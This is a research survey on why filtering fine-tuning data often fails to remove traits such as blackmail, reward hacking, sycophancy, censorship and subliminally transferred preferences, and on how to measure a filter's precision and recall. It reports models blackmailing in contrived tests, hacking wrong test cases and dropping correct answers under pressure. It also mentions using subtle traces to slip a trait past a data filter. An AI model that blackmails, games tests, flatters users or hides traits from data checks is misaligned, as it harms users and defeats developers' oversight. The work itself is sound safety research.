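influence = −∇*φ* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*

Here ∇*ℓ* is the gradient of the loss on the example, and the minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against this gradient. ∇*φ* is the direction in parameter space that most increases the behavior. If the training step lines up with this direction, the example encourages the behavior. *H* describes how the loss curves, which determines how far the parameters would move. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, far too many to compute, so EKFAC approximates it with much smaller matrices. This still took Rosser and Lee about two hours on eight high-end chips. Probes need much less compute, and *Concept Influence* (2026) finds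 that simple ones can match the performance of influence estimates while running more than ten times faster.

### A test with a known answer

Before turning to OLMo's ordinary habits, Rosser and Lee checked the methods on a case where they knew which examples were to blame. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Such advice can cause *emergent misalignment*, the spread of harmful answers to unrelated subjects that Tice and colleagues also saw. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove:

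| Method | Share of the reckless advice removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EKFAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation-based | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

Because each method removed exactly as many examples as there were target examples, the middle column gives both its recall and its precision. EKFAC removed slightly more of the reckless advice than the activation-based method but left about twice as many harmful answers, possibly because the examples it missed mattered more.

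Paulo and colleagues found that some of 5,900 examples of bad career advice contributed more to harmful answers than others. Removing a random fifth hardly changed the rate of harmful answers, which was about 45%. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a safety classifier called WildGuard ranked bad examples above good ones 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for EKFAC, a method for estimating influence. Filtering with EKFAC still worked at least as well.

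The financial test was fairly easy because half the dataset consisted of target examples and all of it was on one subject. It does show that the judge and the probe can find the examples responsible for the behavior when those examples are recognizable.

### What removal did to each habit

The same methods did little better than chance on OLMo's ordinary behaviors. The table combines the removal results with two later checks. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on coding problems. In the second, they tested the mid-trained model as an assistant, either by starting its reasoning with "Okay," or by counting only its usable answers, to see how much of the behavior it already showed.

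| Behavior | Did targeted removal clearly beat random removal? | Did it appear after training on code alone? | Did fine-tuning add much beyond the assistant role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type and other formatting | No | Yes, but less | Yes |
| Presenting both sides | No | Yes | Little or nothing |
| Citing ethical frameworks | No | Yes | Little or nothing |
| Leaning liberal | No | Yes | Little or nothing |
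| Favoring the Chinese government's views | No | Yes | Little or nothing |
| Telling users their feelings are valid | No | Yes, but less | Yes |
| Refusing and redirecting harmful requests | Yes | No | Yes |

Filtering with one probe did seem to remove the references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had barely become an assistant and resembled the mid-trained model on every other behavior too. The researchers also removed examples of presenting both sides in successive steps. The behavior declined at the same rate whether the judge chose the examples or they were chosen at random.

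The result for "your feelings are valid" is the hardest to dismiss. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents, about 50 out of 25,000, contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern". The filters removed 2,500 documents, yet the model used the phrase just as often. Either the rankings missed most of those 50 documents, or the model would use the phrase even without training on them.

Both the probe and the judge could filter out refusal, and the model didn't refuse after training on code alone. When the researchers mixed the coding problems with the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, the model began refusing again, which shows that those examples taught it to refuse.

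Because asterisks mark bold type, the researchers could run a test that didn't depend on any ranking. They removed those asterisks from the training data and kept everything else. The share of answers with bold type did not fall.

### Taught, or only brought out

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these habits through faint signals spread over all the data. Or the mid-trained model may already have learned one or more assistant characters with these habits, and any fine-tuning that puts it into the role brings them out. They favor the second explanation for OLMo, whose mid-training data included an earlier collection of assistant conversations that its developers later reused for fine-tuning.

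A reader made a similar point, that much of OLMo's mid-training resembles its fine-tuning. The researchers had anticipated this and repeated some experiments on the model from before mid-training. After four times as much fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model than on the mid-trained one, especially for validating feelings at 10% removal, but still less well than the researchers expected. This partly fits their explanation, since a model with a less developed assistant character depends more on the fine-tuning data. But it doesn't fully explain why validating feelings was so hard to filter after mid-training, because the researchers' own tests showed that fine-tuning had taught some of that behavior.

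### Objections to the OLMo study

One reader called the paper's title mildly misleading but welcomed experimental support for something practitioners already suspected. Rosser and Lee agreed that their work doesn't apply to pretraining, and said they think of data filtering as something done afterward. The objection is fair, because O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford removed much knowledge by filtering pretraining data. Even in fine-tuning, Rosser and Lee's own filters also worked on refusal and reckless advice.

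Another reader tried to repeat the bold-type test with Claude's help and found that removing bold type from the right part of the data did reduce it in the model's answers. But the reader couldn't reproduce the original gap, in which fine-tuning raised the share of answers with bold type from 29% to 96%. When the prompt was laid out as a chat, the mid-trained model already used bold type 69% of the time. The reader warned that this quick attempt might contain errors or use different questions. If the 69% is right, though, much of the apparent effect of fine-tuning came from how the researchers prompted the mid-trained model, and a filter had less to remove.

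The judge's prompt may be another weakness. Only the description of the behavior changed between targets. The rest of the prompt instructed the judge to ignore the topic, look for signs such as deference and hedging, and give ordinary helpful answers a 0. The judge might therefore have given an ordinary helpful answer full of bold type a 0 for bold type. Its recall on some of these habits could have been much lower than its 97% on reckless advice.

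### Seven reasons a filter might fail

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took up the same problem in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026). They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- Negative emotion: a judge rates how distressed the model sounds, from 0 to 10, after a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarizing documents from that year.
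- Blackmail: in a highly contrived test, the model has an opportunity to use blackmail to get its way.

A reader who quickly tried some related open models found that they doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen did. Date confusion may therefore be less distinctive of Google's models than the study suggests.

The researchers listed seven reasons why such traits might survive filtering:

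| Hypothesis | Why deleting examples would fail |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the trait, and the model generalizes from them to stronger ones |
| Subliminal learning | A teacher's responses pass on the trait even when their content has nothing to do with it |
| A character from pretraining | The model learns that it is Gemini, and copies what it has read about Gemini |
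| A character inferred in fine-tuning | The remaining responses still suggest the kind of assistant that would have the trait |
| Underspecification | The fine-tuning data doesn't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining |
| Bad prompts | Certain requests push the model toward the trait, however good the responses are |
| Fixed by pretraining | The trait would appear after any fine-tuning |

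When its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in the same kind of test, Anthropic considered a similar list of possible causes: training that accidentally encouraged the behavior, bad generalization from other training, and gaps in safety training. Filtering can't fix a gap in safety training, because deleting examples doesn't supply the missing ones.

### Changing the teacher

To distinguish between the seven hypotheses, Google DeepMind's researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on four sets of responses to the same 10,000 prompts, chosen at random from OLMo's fine-tuning data. Three sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The fourth came from the models that had originally answered the prompts for OLMo.

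Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher but not when the student was trained on OLMo's original responses. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, students also showed more of the trait when their teacher was more affected. So pretraining hadn't made these two traits permanent, and the prompts alone didn't cause them. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to OLMo's prompts, whichever model was the teacher, so something in Gemini's own fine-tuning data probably causes it.

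The researchers also count this as evidence against subliminal learning, which normally requires a teacher and student that started from the same parameters. Data attribution might not have caught subliminal learning anyway, since Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) got inconsistent results from gradient-based methods in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* The three traits also responded differently to the same changes, so a single "Gemini character" is unlikely to have caused all of them.

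The most useful experiment compared deleting prompts with keeping them but using a different teacher model's responses. A judge picked out 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date and 540 where a response involved roleplay. For each group, the researchers started with Gemini's responses to all 10,000 prompts, then either dropped the group or replaced its responses with OLMo's.

Replacing the responses to the date prompts removed date confusion, and replacing those to the roleplay prompts removed blackmail. Dropping the same prompts instead had almost no effect. Gemini's responses to just these prompts were also enough to produce the trait when all other responses came from OLMo.

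A filter that deleted the 734 date prompts would have failed even though it found the right examples. Without those examples, the model apparently learns the same habit with dates from the rest of Gemini's responses. New responses give it examples of what to do instead. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that in pretraining, adding good examples of AI behavior worked better than deleting bad ones.

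The blackmail result needs more caution. OLMo almost never recognized the opportunity for blackmail, so its good score may partly reflect a lack of ability. The models trained on OLMo's responses also noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the others, although they blackmailed less even when they noticed it. Nearly every replacement affected the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's responses to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, raised it.

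These experiments tracked the three traits rather than general ability, so it is unknown how much general ability, if any, is lost by replacing a teacher. A new teacher may also pass on unwanted behaviors of its own. *Imprinting* (2026) tests six teacher-student pairs and finds that students pick up a teacher's attitude to harm along with its skill at the task.

### The same pattern in open models

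A follow-up experiment repeated much of this with models that anyone can download. The teacher for negative emotion was Google's Gemma 3, and the student was a pretrained Qwen model. A judge removed the 1,011 of 20,000 responses that showed any trace of negative emotion, but the student still became more negative than one taught by a Llama model. Combining several passes of the judge nearly doubled the number of responses removed but lowered the average negativity score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10, a difference that could be noise. Removing every response that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from believing it was Gemma but left it just as negative, which is evidence against the idea that the student copies what it has read about its teacher.

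For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 and the student was Nemotron, a chat model from Nvidia:

| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 5% |
| All of Gemma's responses | 26% |
| Roleplay prompts dropped | 26% |
| Roleplay prompts answered by Qwen instead | 9% |

The roleplay prompts made up only 4.2% of the data. But the effect isn't universal, since blackmail didn't transfer at all when the student was the pretrained Qwen model.

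The last trait was censorship. A small Llama model learned from a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A classifier found only four responses on sensitive Chinese topics among the 20,000, and removed them. The Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from Gemma lowered the figure to about 5%, while adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

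Low recall is unlikely to explain this result if the target is text about China, because the data contained almost none. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content may be responsible. If so, the classifier was targeting the wrong content, and a broader filter might do better.

### Low recall or a thin spread

A filter can fail because it misses most of the examples that cause the behavior, or because so many examples each contribute a little that removing any reasonable number makes no difference. A better classifier would help only in the first case.

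The test with reckless advice counts against low recall as the main explanation. The probe's recall in that test was only 76%, yet harmful answers fell by 86%. The judge missed 163 reckless examples, yet the model trained on the filtered data gave no harmful answers. If OLMo's habits came from a similarly recognizable set of examples, even a fairly poor filter should have weakened them. However, Paulo and colleagues found that 5% of their bad advice, about 295 examples, could produce the full effect when the model trained on those examples alone. A filter may need very high recall if little of the remaining data counteracts the examples it misses.

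Two studies of DPO preference training give a cleaner comparison because they applied the same attribution method to different behaviors. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) concerns an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, which began to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers took the model's responses from before and after DPO, ran both sets through the pre-DPO model, and compared the activations. They then searched for training pairs in which the accepted and rejected responses differed in a similar way.

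Removing the top-ranked 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs cut the behavior by 63%, with no loss on tests of math, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in math. Removing every pair that involved the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses cut it by 84%. The cause was that, in the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

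Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used the method on OLMo 3 7B. They asked the model factual questions it could answer correctly, then had the user object, for instance by insisting that the answer was wrong. Preference training increased how often the model gave up its correct answer from 12% to 32%. Removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs did not lower this rate.

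The researchers found no examples of this behavior to remove. The user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and the model didn't give in during any of them. Accepted responses endorsed the user's view about as often as rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). Yet training on 75,000 pairs chosen at random from about half of the dataset produced the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the data without reducing the effect.

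The choice of teachers mattered far more. In that half of the data, a large Qwen model had written the accepted responses and a small one, which gave in much less often, had written the rejected ones. Training on it produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates,

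ln(*s*_accepted / *s*_rejected)

explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Preference training exaggerates differences between teachers, and fine-tuning on the accepted responses alone produced less than half the increase, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. But the contrast with Goodfire's result makes it unlikely that the attribution method was simply too weak.

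Filtering can also work on ordinary fine-tuning data. *Concept Influence* describes fine-tuning a Qwen model on the safest 5% of a public set of conversations. The model became as capable as one trained on the whole set and gave fewer harmful answers, although training on the whole set had raised harmful answers by only about 2%.

Most of the failures therefore seem to come more from behaviors being spread thinly across the data than from low recall, though some of OLMo's habits were probably in the model before fine-tuning began. Refusal and compliance are the clearest exceptions. Both depend on how the model treats one recognizable kind of request, and the examples that teach them are recognizable too. Low recall may still explain some of the other failures, especially validating feelings, which filtering could partly remove in the model without mid-training.

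Date confusion fits neither explanation well. Replacing the responses to 7% of the prompts removed it, so its source wasn't spread evenly across the data. But when the researchers deleted those prompts instead, the other 93% could still sustain it.

Recall is also hard to define for a behavior like the one Blank and colleagues studied. If nearly every pair contributes a little to the behavior, nearly every pair counts as a target, and 90% recall would mean deleting about 90% of the dataset.

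## Behaviors that survive a correct filter

In two experiments from 2025, researchers removed every visible example of a behavior from the training data, and the student model still acquired it. These results make it hard to attribute a filter's failure to missed examples.

### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) to make a model express a love of owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that wasn't a plain list in the right format, so the remaining data contained no words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the lists, without the system prompt. The fine-tuned model expressed a much stronger preference for owls than the original did.

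To check whether training on any number lists would shift a model's favorite animal, the researchers also trained control students on lists the model wrote without the owl prompt. The owl students preferred owls more than these controls did, too. The effect, which the researchers call *subliminal learning*, also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when computer code or worked math reasoning replaced the lists.

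Misalignment passed to students in the same way. Removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, didn't prevent it. In another version, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning seemed aligned. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers didn't.

The filters don't seem to have missed anything. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and had language models search for the traits, but neither method reliably found them. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell lists written by a teacher model that prefers pandas from ordinary lists. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random list from the panda-preferring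 teacher above a random ordinary one, was 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The best evidence against a hidden meaning in the lists is that their effect depends on the student model. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If certain numbers had a general association with owls, both students should have learned it. Preferences did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in both directions, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.

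### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small training step on a teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, provided that both started from the same parameters. For a squared-error loss, the core of the argument is short. Suppose that the teacher's parameters have changed by a small amount Δ, for instance because it has learned to like owls. For a given input, let *J* describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, and one training step to reduce that difference moves the student's parameters by

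*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where *η* is the step size. The dot product of this movement with Δ is positive if the student moves toward the teacher:

Δ · (*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η* |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. A student that started from different parameters has a different *J*, so the product could have either sign.

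The proof covers a single small step, so it gives no estimate of how much of a trait the student will pick up. Cloud and colleagues showed that the amount can be large by training a small image classifier to imitate a teacher. The classifier learned to recognize handwritten digits, although its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's scores for digits.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, examined what a student model learns from a teacher's lists of numbers. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activations when they prompted it to love an animal, and the average shift in the student's activations after training. The two shifts pointed in much the same direction. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the lists lost nearly all of their effect. Undoing the shift in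 a trained student removed more than half of the new preference.

The student therefore learns to behave roughly as if it had the missing prompt. This helps predict which traits will pass to the student. The researchers added the teacher's shift directly to an untrained model's activations for each of 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift never made the model name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from the numbers.

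### Replications and a dispute about training settings

Later experiments confirm the effect but show that it varies greatly. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on 10,000 number lists from a teacher whose prompt favored Donald Trump. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. Transfer was weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral. It was usually weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Qwen also became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists meant to promote them.

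Many of these experiments used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Its *rank* limits the number of independent directions in which each part of the model can change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer peaked at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the original parameters. If this were right, developers who use full fine-tuning would face little risk of such transfer.

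*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the peak to the learning rate (the size of each training step), which Nief and colleagues had kept the same for every rank. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank of 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times was much less effective than adding new ones.

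The researchers suggest that limits on training favor simple changes, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler change than memorizing thousands of lists. They chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. Still, a developer can't show that a dataset is safe by testing it with one training method, because the same lists could be harmless in a small trial and pass on a trait in the full run.

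### Cheating after every cheat was removed

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to produce it from honest answers alone. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass the wrong test, the model had to write a special exception for it, and this counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

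1. The model solved the problems under a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests even if it had to write such exceptions. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem to find honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. A language model did the labeling, and a check by hand caught two or three hacks that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

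On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the prompt left in. As one reader objected, this comparison changes both the answers and the prompt. A better control used the honest answers with the original prompt left in, and that model hacked less than before training.

The final code was honest, but each example also contained the reasoning that led to it. Azarbal and colleagues found that the model mentioned the test cases in 50% of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers. The model noticed that the expected results were wrong, considered adding exceptions to match them, and then wrote the correct function. The researchers think training on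 such passages made the model consider hacking more often, and that it then sometimes hacked.

Training on the code without the reasoning would test this directly. Several readers proposed it, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable. Training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers provided a partial test. GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the original prompt left in.

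The researchers conclude that the effect isn't purely subliminal, because it transfers to other base models. That inference is a little weak for models from the same company, since Cloud and colleagues found subliminal transfer between two OpenAI models. The readable discussion of the tests is a simpler explanation, though a hidden signal may also contribute. The evidence covers only one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers doubt that this process explains reward hacking in today's leading models.

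### Perfect precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter's decisions match labels that coders assign by reading the examples. Suppose a filter deletes every reply that mentions an owl and keeps every plain list of numbers. A careful coder would agree with all of its decisions, so its precision and recall are both 100%, but the student trained on the remaining lists still learns to prefer owls.

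If the developer instead defined the target by its effect on the student, nearly every list would count as part of the target, as with the preference pairs that taught OLMo to abandon correct answers. The same filter's recall would then fall to nearly zero.

The labels for the reward hacking were correct, but they covered only the final code. A codebook that also covered reasoning about how to satisfy a wrong test might have helped, since a filter could then have removed those passages. No revision of the codebook would help with the owl lists, because they contain nothing for a coder to notice.

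Deleting harmless text can even create a preference. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers without a teacher model. They estimated how much training on each number would push a model toward a target animal, then masked some of the numbers from the loss. This changed which animal the trained model named as its favorite. The most effective numbers differed between models, even when only the random seed differed. Long and Paulo chose the deletions to produce this result, so an ordinary filter is unlikely to do the same by accident, but the result is a reason to test for unrelated changes after filtering by estimated influence.

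### How far the effect reaches

If subliminal learning needs a teacher closely related to the student, it should matter little when a developer filters web pages or scientific papers for pretraining, because people wrote most of the text on the web and unrelated models wrote much of the rest. It matters more in fine-tuning, where a company may use one of its own models to write examples for another model built from the same base.

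Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how close the relationship has to be. They used small models called Pythia, most with 160 million parameters, and trained students on number lists from teachers with a favorite animal. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical increase in the animal's probability in those successful runs:

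| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
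| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Starting weights here are the random parameters a model has before pretraining. Models don't strictly need to share them for transfer to occur, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues' experiments had suggested, but transfer between unrelated models is usually very weak. A few runs were exceptions, and the largest increase with different weights and data order was 61 points. In Pythia models, the strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

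Tang and colleagues also found that a model has to develop the ability to pick up these preferences. They used copies of Pythia saved at different points in pretraining as teachers and students. The early copies learned little from the numbers, even when a later copy wrote them. This is further reason to expect little effect in early pretraining, although the researchers fine-tuned each copy on number lists instead of adding the lists to its pretraining data.

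Some apparent cases of subliminal learning between unrelated models may come from filters that missed something. In Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model with a preference, such as a favorite country, answered ordinary requests. Rules and a language model removed answers that hinted at the preference, but models from other families still acquired it from the remaining answers. Later work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which people and language models could often identify. The filter's recall was therefore imperfect, and better labels might have reduced the transfer. Someone could also exploit such effects deliberately to get a trait past a data filter.

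Using a language model to rewrite harmful documents, as Maini and colleagues did, also risks passing that model's traits to the student trained on the rewrites. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass on a favorite animal by paraphrasing text faithfully. Despite strict content filtering, two of five preferences passed strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The study covered only animal preferences and couldn't fully rule out small differences in meaning between the original text and the paraphrases. Still, a developer who uses a model to clean up text has reason to choose one unrelated to the student.

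### Using a teacher from another family

The simplest remedy is to have a model from a different family write the training data. Google DeepMind's researchers did this for some of the responses when they removed date confusion from a Gemini student model. However, a company may not have an unrelated model as good as its own.

Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's gives less protection when the student learns from more than finished text. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model did.

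The researchers had already removed mentions of bears from the text, but the teacher's probabilities still favored bears. Developers can filter those probabilities too. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply, and almost no transfer remained between two sizes of Pythia. This filter requires the developer to know which words are related to the trait.

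### Naming the behavior during training

*Inoculation prompting* keeps the training examples and changes the prompt attached to them. If some examples show cheating, the developer adds an instruction to cheat to the training prompt and leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain that the instruction already makes the model show the behavior, so training puts less pressure on the model to make it a general habit. The instruction has to describe the unwanted behavior, since unrelated instructions didn't work.

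Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, express this idea mathematically. In simplified form, the pressure to change a trait depends on

*T*\* − *T*(*C*)

where *T*\* is the level of the trait that the training data rewards and *T*(*C*) is the level the model already shows under prompt *C*. Suppose that 60% of the training answers cheat. If the model cheats 5% of the time without an instruction and 55% with one, the gap shrinks from 55 points to 5. A good inoculation prompt closes the gap for the bad trait but not for the skill the developer wants to teach. Before training, Wichers and colleagues compare how strongly different prompts bring out the bad behavior, because stronger prompts tend to leave less of it afterward.

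The same account fits the reward-hacking experiment. The encouraging prompt explained why the model kept thinking about the tests. When the researchers removed it, training had to make such reasoning more common without any instruction. Azarbal and colleagues call this change of prompt *recontextualization*. A developer can use it in the other direction, by generating answers under a prompt that forbids cheating and training on them under one that permits it. The control experiment gives this idea some support, because a model trained on the same kind of honest answers with the original prompt left in hacked less afterward.

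The main drawback of inoculation is that the behavior can return under other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that, without inoculation, caused misaligned answers 11% of the time. One inoculation prompt cut the rate to 2% when the test had no system prompt, but the rate rose to 13% under some other prompts. With a different inoculation prompt, even telling the model to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant significantly increased misaligned answers.

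Testing only without a system prompt would therefore make the method look safer than it is. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the behavior when they produced activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in wording predicted this less accurately, so a developer can't find all the risky prompts by searching for similar phrases. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a version that teaches the model a new word for the unsafe setting before fine-tuning. Every tested prompt containing the word increased misalignment.

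*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) raises the further objection that any fixed training prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt. Some of the apparent success may then come just from testing the model under a different prompt. Replacing the prompt with added parameters, as the paper proposes, substantially reduced unexpected triggering of the learned behavior.

Inoculation can also affect behaviors the developer wants to keep. Tan and colleagues trained models on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, and found that inoculating against Spanish also changed how well the models learned to use capitals. In reinforcement learning, *Steering RL Training* found that inoculation gave only modest protection against reward hacking and somewhat reduced performance, and that results varied widely between runs. Penalizing answers that a monitor flagged worked better than screening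 them out, but an inaccurate monitor damaged coding ability more when it was used for penalties than for screening.

To use any of these prompts, the developer has to know which behavior to name. If nothing in the data reveals the behavior, examining the trained model still may. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares a model's activations before and after training on number lists, and uses the difference to identify the animal preference it acquired.

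## How to check what a filter removed

If a filtered model still shows the unwanted behavior, a developer can't tell from its test scores alone whether the filter missed the examples that taught it or the model learned it from the rest of the data. The developer also can't tell which deletions made the model lose a useful skill. To find out, the developer has to read some of the removed and kept documents, work out which subjects and writers lost the most text, and train other models for comparison.

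### Estimating precision

Take again the dataset of a million documents, from which the filter removed 28,800 and kept 971,200. The developer doesn't know that 9,000 of the removed documents belong to the target, but coders can estimate the number by reading a random 400. If 125 of these belong to the target, the estimated precision *p* is 31%. With *n* documents read, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

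*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

or 31% ± 4.5 points. Multiplying by 28,800 gives about 9,000 removed target documents, with a range from 7,700 to 10,300. The margin of error depends on how many documents the coders read and hardly at all on how many the filter removed.

The developer should also calculate precision by tokens, because if the documents a filter deletes by mistake are mostly long, it loses more text than a count of documents suggests.

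### Estimating recall

To estimate recall, coders also have to read some of the 971,200 documents that the filter kept. Suppose they read a random 3,000 of these and find no target documents. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − *p*)^3,000

which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. (A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of documents read.) So the filter could have missed some 970 documents, 0.1% of 971,200, and the coders would still have a one in twenty chance of finding none.

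How much this matters depends on how many target documents the filter removed. If it removed 9,000, missing 970 would still mean a recall of 90%. If it removed only 500, recall could be as low as 34%.

In the worked example the filter missed 1,000 documents, so the coders would probably find about three of them in a sample of 3,000. Finding three is consistent with anywhere from 200 to 2,800 missed documents, or a recall between 76% and 98%. To narrow the recall range to between 88% and 92%, the coders would have to read about 97,000 documents.

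They can do better by using the classifier's scores, since most missed documents score just below the threshold. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one would have caught 800 of the 1,000 missed documents. The developer can divide the kept documents at that lower score and have the coders read a larger share of the upper group:

| Kept documents | Number | Target documents missed | Read in a random 3,000 | Read when sampling by score |
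|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 80,000 | 800 | 247 | 1,100 |
| Well below the threshold | 891,200 | 200 | 2,753 | 1,900 |

The coders would now expect to find about 11 missed documents instead of three. For each group, the developer multiplies the share found by the number of documents in the group, then adds the results. The standard error falls from about 570 documents to 390, as it would if the coders read 6,400 documents chosen at random.

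Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. Even if the coders read 1,900 of those documents and found nothing, the group could still contain about 1,400 that the filter missed. It would also contain documents on any topic the classifier fails to recognize. A word list or an unrelated model can pick out suspicious documents from the group for the coders to read, as long as the developer counts them separately as a third group.

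### Labeling the samples

Coders who know that the filter removed a document may look harder for a reason to call it harmful, so it is better to mix removed and kept documents in random order, hide the scores, and have two coders label each document independently. The developer can then report their agreement as kappa or alpha and calculate precision from each coder's labels. If precision is 25% using one coder's labels and 38% using the other's, that 13-point gap matters more than the sampling error of 4.5 points.

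People tend to overlook what they are searching for when it is rare. Adding some known target documents to the sample shows how many the coders miss. The developer has to leave the added documents out of the final count.

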